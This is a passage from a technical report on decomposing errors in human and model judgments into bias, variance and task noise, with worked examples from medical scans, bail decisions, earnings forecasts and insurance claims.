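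| Measure (misses in thousands of dollars) | Team A | Team B | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 100% | 50% | B |
| Average miss | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Average squared miss | 4 | 4.5 | A |
| Average cubed miss | 8 | 13.5 | A |

Variance looks worse relative to bias when the measure of error gives more weight to large misses. Bear and Cushman (2020), in *Loss Functions Modulate the Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-off*, studied this by simulating errors that followed a bell curve and raising the size of each miss to different powers. With squared error, one unit of squared bias did as much harm as one unit of variance. Variance did more harm with cubed error, and bias did more with powers below two. With a power of one half, adding variance to a badly biased set of answers even reduced the average loss, because some of the scattered answers landed on the target. Variance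 can help under right-or-wrong scoring for the same reason.

The measure of error should reflect what mistakes cost. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives what it would cost the firm if the right figure for a case was $100,000 and an employee said $115,000 or $85,000. Asking about a $30,000 error as well would show how the cost grows with the size of the error. If doubling the error roughly quadruples the cost, squared error fits.

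Neither squared error nor right-or-wrong scoring fits when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If missing a tumor is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best answer is "tumor" whenever the chance of one is above 10%. A doctor who calls for a biopsy at a 20% chance is therefore making the right decision, but looks biased under right-or-wrong scoring. A hospital that tried to correct this apparent bias could end up retraining its doctors to miss more cancers.

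### When disagreement is not error

Disagreement is not always a sign that somebody is mistaken, though this report has so far treated it that way. Character Lab, a nonprofit that publishes psychological research for schools, distinguishes matters of opinion from judgments, which it defines as questions where people can reasonably expect a correct answer to exist, even if nobody knows it. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein similarly defines noise as "unjustified variability in judgments", so justified variability does not count as noise.

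Error is hard to define in criminal sentencing. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge for the main goal of the sentence in four of the 16 cases, and a majority named the same goal in only three cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer prison terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate. (They named the goal after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalizing.) Two judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about what punishment is for, and no outcome would prove either of them wrong. There is then no truth t and no best achievable prediction p. An analyst can still calculate the scatter around the group answer, but it no longer measures error, and averaging more judges doesn't bring the sentence closer to a correct one. The same doubt applies to ratings of scientific papers, where one specialist may care more about novelty and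 another about method.

The usual reply is that scatter is unfair even when each answer is defensible. Partridge and Eldridge start from the principle that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge he gets. Uhl and Pickett argue that the law's wide sentencing ranges, which exist so that judges can adjust to circumstances, also let them treat identical defendants differently. Equal treatment is a good reason to want less scatter, and an audit can measure how much there is, but splitting the error into bias, variance and task noise does not strengthen that argument.

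Many tasks mix the two kinds of disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines the human ratings that researchers use to check language models that grade text. It separates differences in how raters understand the task, lapses of attention, and differences that arise only because raters must choose one option when they find several reasonable. Only the lapses are clearly errors. Better instructions can reduce differences in understanding, and letting raters mark every answer they would accept removes the differences caused by having to choose one.

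When a decision combines a forecast with a choice of values, the analyst can ask for the forecast separately. For example, a judge who imprisons someone to prevent further crimes relies on an estimate of how likely that person is to reoffend. For offenders who are released, the analyst can compare that estimate with whether they reoffended and split the error into bias, variance and task noise.

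## Estimating the best achievable prediction

An organization with several judges' answers on closed cases can calculate the group answer and the scatter around it directly. It has to estimate the best achievable prediction, because nobody observes it. A biopsy shows that a patient had a tumor, but not whether the scan alone justified an 80% or a 20% chance. The split between bias and task noise depends on that chance. A poor estimate shifts error from one to the other without changing their total, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake.

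When many cases share the same information, an analyst can estimate the best achievable prediction by counting outcomes. If loan officers see only a form with four yes-or-no boxes, there are 16 possible forms, and a bank with 10,000 closed loans probably has hundreds of examples of most of them. If 20% of the applicants with one set of answers defaulted, the best achievable prediction for that set is about a 20% chance of default. Scans and 100-page files never repeat, so the analyst needs a model that estimates the chance of an outcome from similar cases.

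### A recipe for the benchmark

The method that Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues used on the election photographs also applies to other tasks. An analyst trains a model on the information the judges had, then adds the judges' answers in a simple regression. The analyst then checks whether the result is calibrated, meaning that outcomes happen about as often as predicted, and whether accuracy has stopped rising as the training data grow.

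Adding the judges' answers to a model's inputs matters most when the judges are good. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) compared stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings with forecasts that machine-learning models made from accounts and share prices. It expressed squared error as a percentage of average squared earnings, so forecasting zero for every company would score 100%. For earnings one year ahead, the analysts scored 11.0% and the best model 15.6%. Using that model as the benchmark would give the analysts a negative bias component, which is impossible. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the models' inputs reduced the error to 9.7%, lower than either achieved alone.

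If an organization has only a few hundred cases, the model may get a weight near zero in the regression, and the analyst would then have no evidence of what the judges missed.

Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. About 45% of the held-out photographs in the newspaper quiz showed Trump neighborhoods, so a model that gave every photograph a 45% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Checking calibration can reveal probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough, but a model can pass the check while ignoring half the evidence. The recipe therefore also checks whether accuracy has levelled off, and trying a second kind of model is a further safeguard.

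A single model can also be unreliable on individual cases even when its overall accuracy is stable. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model on each of 101 resampled versions of one training set and compared the models' predictions of whether the same defendants would reoffend. For about half the defendants, the chance that two of the models would agree was below 0.7. A value of 0.7 means that roughly 18 of the 101 models disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the models split about evenly.

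An analyst who used one such model to list the cases the judges "got wrong" would get a different list with another model. Averaging many models makes the benchmark steadier. Cooper and colleagues also have the combined model give no prediction when its members disagree too much, and an analyst could likewise leave those cases out when looking for the cues that mislead people. These cases matter less for the overall split, since in many of them either answer is probably about equally likely to be right.

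### What a weak benchmark does to the split

Suppose a department's scans contain enough information for 80% accuracy, but the best model the hospital can build reaches only 75%. The doctors' majority vote is right on 70% of scans, and the average doctor is right on 62%.

| | True split | Split measured with the 75% model |
|---|---|---|
| Task noise | 20 points | 25 points |
| Bias | 10 points | 5 points |
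| Variance | 8 points | 8 points |

Five points of bias are now counted as task noise. Variance stays the same because its calculation does not use the benchmark. Measured bias is therefore a lower bound, as it was for the newspaper quiz, and measured task noise is an upper bound.

A large bias estimate is more trustworthy than a large task-noise estimate. A department that measures 15 points of bias on a decent sample has a real problem, even if its model is poor. A department that measures only one point may have excellent doctors or a poor model, so a large task-noise estimate is weak grounds for buying a new scanner.

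The lower bound holds when the analyst subtracts the model's error from the doctors' error. Under squared error, the difference is (p − g)² − (p − q)², where q is the model's estimate, and this can never be larger than the true squared bias, (p − g)². The bound can fail if the analyst instead puts q in place of p in the bias term. Take the scan with a 0.8 chance of a tumor, and suppose the doctors' average answer is exactly 0.8 while the model's estimate is 0.6. The doctors have no bias, but the substitution gives them a squared bias of (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Subtracting the errors gives 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, and the analyst can at least tell from the negative result that the model is at fault.

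### When the model has information the judges lacked

A model with more information than the doctors had causes the opposite mistake, overstating their bias. Suppose the scans allow at most 80% accuracy and the doctors' majority vote reaches 78%, so the true bias is 2 points. The hospital trains its model on the whole patient record, including a blood test that came back the day after the doctors read the scan, and the model reaches 90%. The measured bias is now 12 points, and the head of the department pays for a training course that could raise accuracy by at most 2 points. The other 10 points are task noise, which getting the blood test earlier would remove.

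Such leaks can be hard to spot. A billing code may have been added after the diagnosis, or the record may show that a patient had a portable scan, which hospitals often use for people too ill to move. The safest procedure is to note when each item entered the record, delete everything that came after the judge's answer, and ask a few judges whether they would have seen what remains.

Some information is hard to classify, such as an old scan that was two clicks away but that nobody opened. If the analyst includes it in the benchmark, failing to open it counts as bias, which a reminder on the screen might fix. If the analyst leaves it out, the same failure counts as task noise. The hospital should decide beforehand whether the benchmark covers only the information staff opened or everything they could have opened.

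A benchmark can also use the same information as the judges and still give a result that holds only under the test's conditions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared people with algorithms at predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The two performed about equally well under the conditions of an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, in which people learned immediately whether each answer was right. The algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their advantage was especially large when people got no immediate feedback, and the algorithms also did better when the case descriptions contained more risk factors. Loan officers and bail judges rarely get immediate feedback in their daily work, so an audit that provides it would probably make them look less biased than they are.

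### When judges' decisions determine which outcomes exist

In many organizations the judges decide which outcomes anyone will see. A bank, for example, never learns what happened to the applicants it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects the benchmark as well as the scoring, because the model can learn only from the cases that judges let through. Suppose bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, tend to release risky-looking defendants whose families have come to court, and these defendants then behave well. Because the file doesn't mention the families, a model trained on the released defendants will rate risky-looking people as fairly safe and underestimate the risk of those in jail.

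Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied this problem with bail decisions in New York City. They used the fact that courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more people than others. To see how this helps, suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and the two groups are alike on average.

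- The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 commit a crime or miss their court date.
- The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do.
- The model picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. If 7 of those 10 are among the 18, then 80 people remain free and 11 of them misbehave.

At the same release rate, the model has 11 failures and the strict judge has 14. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, so it can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judge detained.

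Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated replacing the judges' decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The second figure involves releasing many people whom judges had detained, so it depends on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. The gains are probably too large to come only from gaps in the data.

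Judges may also disagree with the model for good reasons that are not prediction errors. In a study of New York City judges, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes that release decisions may reflect a judge's own preferences, or information missing from the data, rather than mistakes about who will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a judge may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or may care about racial inequity.

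Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) gives a way to detect some mistakes without knowing a judge's preferences. If a judge predicts well and releases everyone whose risk is below some threshold, the people released should on average be below that threshold and the people detained above it. This holds whatever the threshold is, and even if the judge knows things that aren't in the file. So if the same threshold applies to two kinds of defendant, the released defendants of one kind shouldn't turn out riskier on average than the detained defendants of the other.

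The test requires limits on how risky the detained people were, which can be estimated from the decisions of more lenient colleagues. In another invented example, a strict judge sees 100 defendants who have never missed a court date and releases 60, of whom 8 misbehave. A lenient colleague sees a similar 100 and releases 90, of whom 15 misbehave. Depending on how the 10 people the colleague detained would have behaved, between 15 and 25 of every such 100 would misbehave if all were released. Since 8 of those the strict judge released misbehaved, between 7 and 17 of that judge's 40 detainees would have misbehaved too, or 17.5% to 42.5%. If the strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed court dates before, and half of those misbehave, the judge is giving too little weight to missed court dates, because no single threshold can justify releasing a group with a 50% rate while detaining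 one with a rate of at most 42.5%.

Rambachan applied this kind of test to New York City judges and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly and still pass the test. The result also depends on the researcher's assumption about which characteristics don't affect a judge's threshold. If a judge is deliberately lenient towards some group, the pattern reflects a preference rather than a mistake. The 20% can't be converted into points of bias, because a mistake that only one judge makes counts as variance.

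Answering a question about a whole group of defendants may not require a prediction for each case. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) tested whether differences in risk explain the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City. They used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate what each group's average risk would be if everyone were released. Two thirds of the gap remained after they accounted for risk. An organization that suspects one particular bias could use this approach even if it lacks the data for a full benchmark.

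Emergency doctors create the same gap in the data when they decide whom to test for a heart attack, because untested patients have no test result. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict a patient's risk from the medical record and used later events as a substitute for the missing results. If doctors had good reasons, not shown in the record, for leaving patients with high predicted risk untested, those patients should have done well. Instead, they went on to suffer serious events, including deaths. Doctors also tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained little from it. Comparing shifts that tested more with shifts that tested less supported both findings.

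A hospital that earns money from tests might test too many people, but that doesn't easily explain why doctors tested low-risk patients while leaving high-risk ones untested. The doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Some doubt remains about the untested patients, because a heart attack in the weeks after a visit isn't quite the same as a positive test during it. But the approach is practical, since many organizations that lack the proper outcome for some cases have a later event that is close to it.

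### When only one judge sees each case

In most workplaces each case goes to one person, so without an audit there is no scatter to measure. De Silva and Thesmar's study shows how much can still be learned. Many analysts may follow the same company, but the study used only their median forecast for each company and year, so its method would work the same way with one forecaster per company.

They split the difference between the analysts' squared error and the model's into three parts:

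analysts' error − model's error = bias + variance − information advantage

Bias here is the analysts' misreading of public information. Variance, which the economists call noise, is movement in the forecasts unrelated to public information or the company's real prospects. The information advantage is information that analysts have and the model lacks, for example from talking to managers.

In an invented example, four companies have identical accounts and earn an average of $10 a share. A model using public data has the same inputs for all four, so its best prediction for each is $10.

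| Company | Analysts' forecast | Actual earnings | Forecast minus average forecast ($12) | Earnings minus average earnings ($10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | +3 | +2 |
| B | 13 | 12 | +1 | +2 |
| C | 11 | 8 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 9 | 8 | −3 | −2 |

- Bias: analysts looking at these accounts forecast $12 on average, when $10 was right, so the squared bias is 4.
- Information advantage: the last two columns move together, which can happen only if the analysts know something that isn't in the accounts. The average of their products is (6 + 2 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 4.
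- Variance: the fourth column has an average square of 5. Real knowledge explains 4 of that, and the remaining 1 is variance.

The analysts' average squared error is 5 and the model's is 4, and the difference of 1 equals 4 + 1 − 4. The task noise for someone with the analysts' information is the model's error minus the analysts' information advantage, or 4 − 4 = 0. In practice, task noise would never be zero.

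Real companies have different accounts, so de Silva and Thesmar trained one set of models to predict earnings from public data and another to predict the analysts' forecasts from the same data. The gap between the two predictions gives the bias, and what each set of models fails to predict takes the place of the last two columns. They used American companies' annual earnings reports from 1990 to 2020 and forecasts that analysts issued within 45 days of the previous report. They ran the whole procedure with seven machine-learning methods. These are the averages, as percentages of average squared earnings (after dividing by share price):

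| Forecast horizon | Information advantage | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Two years | 4.6 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Three years | 5.6 | 12.6 | 8.7 |

Analysts have about as much information that the model lacks when they forecast three years ahead as when they forecast one year ahead. But they use public information far less well at longer horizons, and their forecasts become more erratic. At one year, their information advantage outweighs their bias and variance combined, so a firm that replaced its analysts with the model would lose accuracy. At two years, the model is more accurate, with an error of 26.2% against the analysts' 36.7%. De Silva and Thesmar suggest that when the future is hard to predict, people fall back on a rough first guess that stays too close to current earnings.

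Part of the change between horizons could come from differences in which companies are sampled. The sample shrinks from 41,208 company-years at one year to 11,533 at three, because analysts make long forecasts mainly for larger, older and more profitable firms. When the economists used only company-years with forecasts at all three horizons, the information advantage was still flat, and bias and variance still rose steadily.

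The method assumes that analysts give their private information the correct weight. If they overreact to a tip from a manager, the calculation overstates both their information advantage and their variance. The economists relaxed this assumption in a further analysis, which required two new ones about how the number of analysts affects the forecasts. They found signs of overreaction at long horizons and a less steep rise in variance, but the results for bias didn't change.

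If analysts use a pattern in the accounts that a model misses, the calculation counts that pattern as private information. At three years, the estimate of bias ranges from 8.4% to 17.0% across the seven methods. The economists consider their results fairly stable, but that range is wide for a firm deciding how much to spend on training. The order of the three parts also changes under one method, where variance is slightly larger than bias.

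The calculation's variance figure also includes some error that the three-way split would count as bias. De Silva and Thesmar estimated that, at a three-year horizon, the figure would fall from 6.5% with one analyst to 3.2% with the median of an unlimited number. The remaining 3.2% consists of errors that the analysts share but that public data can't predict. These errors stay in the group answer, so they belong to bias. An organization with only one forecaster per case can't separate these shared errors from true variance, so its variance figure is the upper limit on what second opinions could remove.

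### Estimating the lowest possible error directly

Some researchers have tried to estimate the lowest achievable error without building a model. Under right-or-wrong scoring, someone who knew the true chance p for every case would always give the likelier answer and be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The lowest possible error is the average of these probabilities across cases. For three cases with chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, it is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 27%. The calculation needs only the probabilities, not the scans or files, which is useful when privacy rules protect the records. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) quotes a formula for the estimate's precision. With 2,000 cases and exact probabilities, the estimate would be within about 1.5 percentage points of the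 truth 95% of the time.

Nobody has the exact probabilities. One substitute is to collect several labels for each case and use the share that are "yes", but with few labels this underestimates the error floor. If a case is a true coin flip and has three labels, the minority share is zero a quarter of the time and one third otherwise, so the estimated floor averages 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Ushio and colleagues proved that this shortfall shrinks quickly for clear cases and slowly for close ones. For a case with a 0.8 chance, it is at most about 0.27 divided by the number of labels. For a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, their result limits the estimate's error to about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 56 under earlier theory.

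These guarantees assume that the labels come up "yes" as often as the true outcome does. In machine learning the labels usually come from people, which can mislead a diagnosis of human judgment. If a hospital used its own doctors' answers as labels, the minority share would be the share of doctors who disagree with the majority, so the hospital would mistake variance for task noise.

The recorded answers in CIFAR-10, a standard test set for image recognition, date from before its creators shrank the pictures. Other researchers later asked about 50 people per picture to label the shrunken versions, and these people were often unsure. The lowest achievable error calculated from their labels was higher than the error of an existing model, which is impossible if the labels are right.

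Ushio and colleagues correct such probabilities using known outcomes, and they show that calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose half the scans have a 0.1 chance of a tumor and half have 0.9. Someone who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives a floor of 50% when the real one is 10%. Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which sorts the cases by stated probability and replaces each probability with the frequency observed among neighboring cases, never letting the corrected value fall as the stated one rises. The estimate approaches the true floor as the number of cases grows, provided the stated probabilities put the cases in the right order, even if they are all too extreme or too close to 0.5.

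Ushio and colleagues mention a doctor's subjective confidence as one possible source of such probabilities. But doctors who mistake calcium deposits for tumors rank those scans too high, so the condition fails for the kind of group an analyst wants to diagnose. The estimated floor is then too high, and the doctors' bias is counted as task noise, as it is with a weak model. Using a model's predictions instead doesn't solve the problem, because for calibrated predictions the formula returns the model's error rate. The direct method is most useful where many true outcomes exist for identical information, as with the bank's 16 forms. Elsewhere, the analyst still has to build the best benchmark the data allow.

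## Calculating the three parts

Once an organization has the judgments, the outcomes and a benchmark, it can calculate the three parts. The calculation for squared error takes only a few lines. Right-or-wrong scoring needs more care because variance sometimes reduces the error, and a small panel of judges can make variance look like bias.

### Squared error

Four underwriters estimate the cost of the same insurance claim, in thousands of dollars, as 60, 70, 80 and 90. The best achievable prediction from the file is 65. The actual costs of claims with files like this one vary around 65 with a variance of 100, so a typical claim costs about 10 more or less than that. The group answer is the mean of the four estimates, 75.

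- Task noise: 100
- Squared bias: (65 − 75)² = 100
- Variance: (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 4 = 125

Scoring the underwriters one at a time confirms the total of 325. The one who said 60 is 5 away from the best achievable prediction, so their expected squared error is 5² + 100 = 125. The other three have expected squared errors of 125, 325 and 725, and the average of the four is 325.

A real claim has only one final cost, so nobody can read the 100 of task noise off a single file. The analyst instead calculates three squared errors for every claim and averages each of them over many claims. Suppose this claim ends up costing 72, and the benchmark happens to be perfect:

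- The four underwriters have an average squared error of (12² + 2² + 8² + 18²) / 4 = 134.
- The group answer has a squared error of 3² = 9.
- The benchmark has a squared error of 7² = 49.

The underwriters' error minus the group answer's error is 125, which is exactly the variance and would be the same whatever the claim had cost. The group answer's error minus the benchmark's is −40, far from the true squared bias of 100, because this claim's cost happened to be closer to 75 than to 65. Over many claims like this one, the difference averages 100, but its standard deviation is 200, so reducing the standard error to 20 takes about 100 claims. Measuring bias therefore takes many more cases than measuring variance.

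These figures are correct if the firm employs only these four underwriters. If it employs 200 and picked four for the audit, the squared bias and the variance both need a correction. The four estimates lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all 200, so 125 is too low for the variance. Dividing the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4 gives 500 / 3 = 166.7. The mean of the four also differs from the mean of all 200 by chance. On average, the square of that difference is the variance divided by the number of judges, here 166.7 / 4 = 41.7, which was included in the original squared bias. The corrected squared bias is 100 − 41.7 = 58.3. The total is still 325, because the correction only moves 41.7 from squared bias to variance.

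The corrected squared bias can be negative for a single case. If the best achievable prediction had been 75, the same as the group answer, it would be −41.7. The analyst should keep such values when averaging over cases, because replacing them with zero would bring back the overstatement that the correction removes.

The same steps work when judges state probabilities and the outcome is recorded as 0 or 1. The squared gap between the two is called the Brier score. Most other measures of error can't be split this way. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a split "clean" if the three parts add up to the total, task noise depends only on the outcomes, variance only on the judges' answers, and bias only on the best achievable prediction and the group answer. He proved that among measures that give the same result when the answer and the truth are swapped, only squared error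 has a clean split, apart from versions on a changed scale such as squared error between logarithms. The average miss and right-or-wrong scoring therefore have no clean split.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos's fuller account of the work described earlier, gives the formula for right-or-wrong scoring. The formula applies to one case at a time, and its simplest form is for cases with two possible answers, such as "tumor" and "no tumor". The best answer is the one more often true of cases with the same information.

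- N, the task noise, is the chance that the best answer turns out to be wrong.
- B, the bias, is 0 if most judges give the best answer and 1 if most give the other one.
- V, the variance, is the share of judges who disagree with the majority.

If a is the share of judges who give the best answer, then:

expected error = c₁ × N + B + c₂ × V

Here c₁ = 2a − 1, while c₂ is +1 if the majority gives the best answer and −1 if it doesn't.

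The coefficients follow from two steps. A judge who gives the best answer is wrong with probability N. A judge who gives the other answer is wrong whenever the best answer is right, which has probability 1 − N. The average error is therefore:

a × N + (1 − a) × (1 − N) = (2a − 1) × N + (1 − a)

This accounts for c₁. The remaining term, 1 − a, is the share of judges who don't give the best answer. If the majority gives the best answer, these judges are the dissenters, so 1 − a equals V. If the majority gives the other answer, the dissenters are those who give the best answer, so a equals V. Then 1 − a equals 1 − V, which is B − V because B is 1 in this case.

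So variance adds error where the majority gives the best answer and removes error where it doesn't. The best answer doesn't depend on how a case turns out. Suppose seven of ten doctors say "tumor" and three say "no tumor", so V is 0.3 whichever answer is best. If "tumor" is best, the three dissenters are mistaken and add error. If "no tumor" is best, they are the only doctors who avoid the mistake, and persuading them to agree with their colleagues would raise the error.

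Valentini and Dietterich (2000), in a study of a machine-learning method called the support vector machine, break the same result down into three questions about a single answer: whether the outcome matched the best answer, whether the majority gave the best answer, and whether this judge agreed with the majority. The judge is wrong if one or all three of the answers are "no", and right if two are, because two cancel out. When the majority gives the best answer, the error is therefore N + V − 2NV. The last term is subtracted because a judge who disagrees with a correct majority is right by luck when the outcome differs from the best answer. When the majority is wrong, the error is 1 minus that amount.

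Domingos points out that task noise can also reduce the error. When most judges give the wrong answer, c₁ is negative, and with more task noise, surprising outcomes match their answers more often.

With more than two possible answers, dissent from a wrong majority helps less, because some dissenters are wrong too. James gives an example that fits a patient with three possible diagnoses, X, Y and Z, whose chances are 50%, 40% and 10%. In each of two groups of doctors, half say Y, so both majorities miss the most likely diagnosis. In the first group, 40% say X and 10% say Z, while in the second, 10% say X and 40% say Z. V is 0.5 for both groups, yet the average doctor is wrong 59% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second. Someone who always followed the majority would be wrong 60% of the time, so the same amount of disagreement lowers the first group's error rate by 1 point and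 raises the second's by 11.

Domingos also extends the formula to mistakes that aren't equally bad. The example here again assumes that missing a tumor is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and it ignores task noise. A doctor who dissents from a majority that is missing a tumor prevents nine times as much harm as one who dissents from a majority that is raising a false alarm.

### From the formula to the accuracy gaps

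The three parts in the newspaper quiz table are differences between accuracies (100%, 75.2%, 70.7% and 62.7%), calculated without these coefficients. James calls the gap between the best answer and the majority the "systematic effect", and the gap between the majority and the average judge the "variance effect". Both follow from the same definitions of N, B and V.

On any one case, the best answer is right with probability 1 − N and the other answer with probability N. Switching from the wrong side to the right side therefore gains 1 − 2N, which gives:

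- majority's error − best answer's error = (1 − 2N) × B
- average judge's error − majority's error = (1 − 2N) × c₂ × V

Adding N to these two gaps gives the average judge's error:

N + (1 − 2N) × (B + c₂V)

This equals the total from Domingos's formula. The share of judges who don't give the best answer is B + c₂V, so c₁ = 1 − 2 × (B + c₂V). Substituting that into his formula and multiplying out gives the same expression. The only difference is that Domingos's formula subtracts the overlap, 2N × (B + c₂V), from task noise, while the accuracy-gap version subtracts it from bias and variance.

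The gaps are the better guide to a remedy because they show how many points of accuracy could be gained. Moving the majority to the best answer raises its chance of being right by 90 points on a scan with N = 0.05, but by only 10 on a scan with N = 0.45. B is 1 for both scans, so averaging B counts them as equally worth fixing. The weight also explains why error can't be split cleanly under right-or-wrong scoring. If instead 60% of doctors give the best answer on each of these scans, V is 0.4 for both, but disagreement lowers accuracy by 36 points on the first and 4 on the second. No measure that depends only on the doctors' answers can produce both numbers.

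### A worked example with 100 scans

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans of three kinds. On 60 clear scans, nearly everyone gives the best answer. On another 20, calcium deposits mislead most doctors. The other 20 are blurry, and even the best answer is often wrong.

| Kind of scan | Number | N | Doctors who give the best answer | Errors by the best answer | Errors by the majority | Errors by the average doctor |
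|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.05 | 90% | 3 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Deposits | 20 | 0.10 | 30% | 2 | 18 | 13.2 |
| Blurry | 20 | 0.40 | 60% | 8 | 8 | 9.6 |
| All | 100 | | | 13 | 29 | 31.2 |

The average doctor's error rate is a × N + (1 − a) × (1 − N). For a clear scan, this is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, or 8.4 errors in 60 such scans.

The best achievable error is 13%, the majority's is 29% and the average doctor's is 31.2%. Task noise is therefore 13 points, bias is 16 points and variance is 2.2 points. All the bias comes from the scans with deposits.

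James calls the 2.2 points the variance effect, which is the error that disagreement adds on some cases minus the error it removes on others. Doctors who disagree with a correct majority add 5.4 points on the clear scans and 1.6 on the blurry ones, 7.0 in all. Doctors who disagree with a wrong majority remove 4.8 points on the scans with deposits. A vote among all the doctors would remove both effects, so it would reduce error by only 2.2 points.

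On average, 20% of the doctors disagree with the majority, so an analyst who looked only at disagreement would expect a vote to improve accuracy by far more than 2.2 points. Calculating the 2.2 doesn't require a benchmark, because it is the majority's accuracy minus the average doctor's. Splitting it into 7.0 minus 4.8 does, because the analyst has to know which scans the majority gets wrong.

For the same scans, the three terms of Domingos's formula are quite different:

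| | Task noise term | Bias term | Variance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gaps | 13.0 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 31.2 |
| Formula with c₁ and c₂ | 3.2 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 31.2 |

The bias term is 20 because the majority is wrong on 20 scans. The variance term, which Domingos calls net variance, is 8.0 mainly because disagreement on the blurry scans counts in full, even though either answer is nearly as good as the other. Anyone comparing published variance figures should first check which version of variance each one uses.

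Setting task noise to zero, as Domingos did in his experiments, would raise bias from 16 points to 29 in this example. James warns that this shortcut can lead to the wrong remedy, and gives the example of a program that classified skin diseases. When he estimated task noise from the recorded diagnoses of similar patients, bias added 2.3 points to the program's error and variance added 2.9. With task noise set to zero, the bias figure would have been 4.3, and the obvious advice would have been to make the program more flexible, when it probably needed to be simpler.

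### Small panels make variance look like bias

The example assumes that the hospital knows what the majority of all its doctors would say. An audit usually has only a few answers per case, and the majority answer in a small panel often differs from that of the whole group.

If 60% of all doctors give the best answer on a scan with no task noise, the true bias is zero and the average doctor's 40% error is all variance. In a panel of three doctors, the majority is right only if all three give the best answer (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. An analyst using this panel would therefore measure 35.2 points of bias and 4.8 points of variance. The hospital would then book a training course, although it mainly needs to combine the doctors' answers.

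| Doctors on the panel | Panels with a right majority | Points misread as bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2 |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4 |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2 |

The 4.8 is still a fair estimate of what a vote among three doctors would gain, but the panel can't show how much a larger vote would gain.

On scans where most doctors are wrong, small panels understate the bias. If only 30% of doctors give the best answer, a panel of three still has a right majority 21.6% of the time, so the analyst misses some of the bias. With panels of three, the 100 scans above would show 15.5 points of bias on average, close to the true 16, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The panels would add 2.9 points of false bias on the clear and blurry scans and miss 3.5 points of real bias on the scans with deposits. A department with fewer misleading scans would greatly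 overstate its bias.

Panels with an even number of members can tie. Valentini and Dietterich count a case as biased when exactly half of the answers are correct. Under that rule, a panel of four on the 60% scan would have a correct majority only 47.5% of the time. Counting a tie as half right seems fairer and gives 64.8%, the same as a panel of three.

Even 100 judges may be too few when there are many possible answers. James tested a classification method on simulated data with 26 categories, where theory predicts practically no bias. With 100 versions of the method as judges, he still measured a bias of 1.6%, which he attributed to the small number of versions.

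Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, showed that estimates of the parts taken directly from the observed frequencies are biased, and how to correct them. Their split differs from Domingos's. For two possible answers, it is equivalent to scoring "tumor" as 1 and "no tumor" as 0 and using squared error. The squared bias is the squared difference between the share of doctors who say "tumor" and the chance of a tumor. The variance is the share who say "tumor" times the share who say "no tumor". A wrong answer has a squared error of 1 and a right one has 0, so the parts add up to the ordinary error rate.

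Because this is squared error, the correction from the underwriters' example applies exactly. On the scan with no task noise where 60% of doctors give the best answer, the true squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24. With three doctors, the uncorrected estimates average 0.24 for squared bias and 0.16 for variance, so bias wrongly appears larger than variance. Multiplying the variance by 3/2 gives 0.24, and subtracting a third of that from the squared bias gives 0.16.

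The squared-error split defines bias less usefully. If a scan has a 0.8 chance of a tumor and every doctor says "tumor", they are all giving the best answer, but the squared bias is still (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. On the 100 scans, this split gives 9.45 points of task noise, 7.35 of bias and 14.4 of variance. The variance is much larger than 2.2 because it measures the gain in squared error from reporting the share of doctors who say "tumor" as a probability, while the 2.2 measures the gain in accuracy from a vote. A hospital that can act on probabilities may well prefer the larger figure, but it can't expect that gain from a vote.

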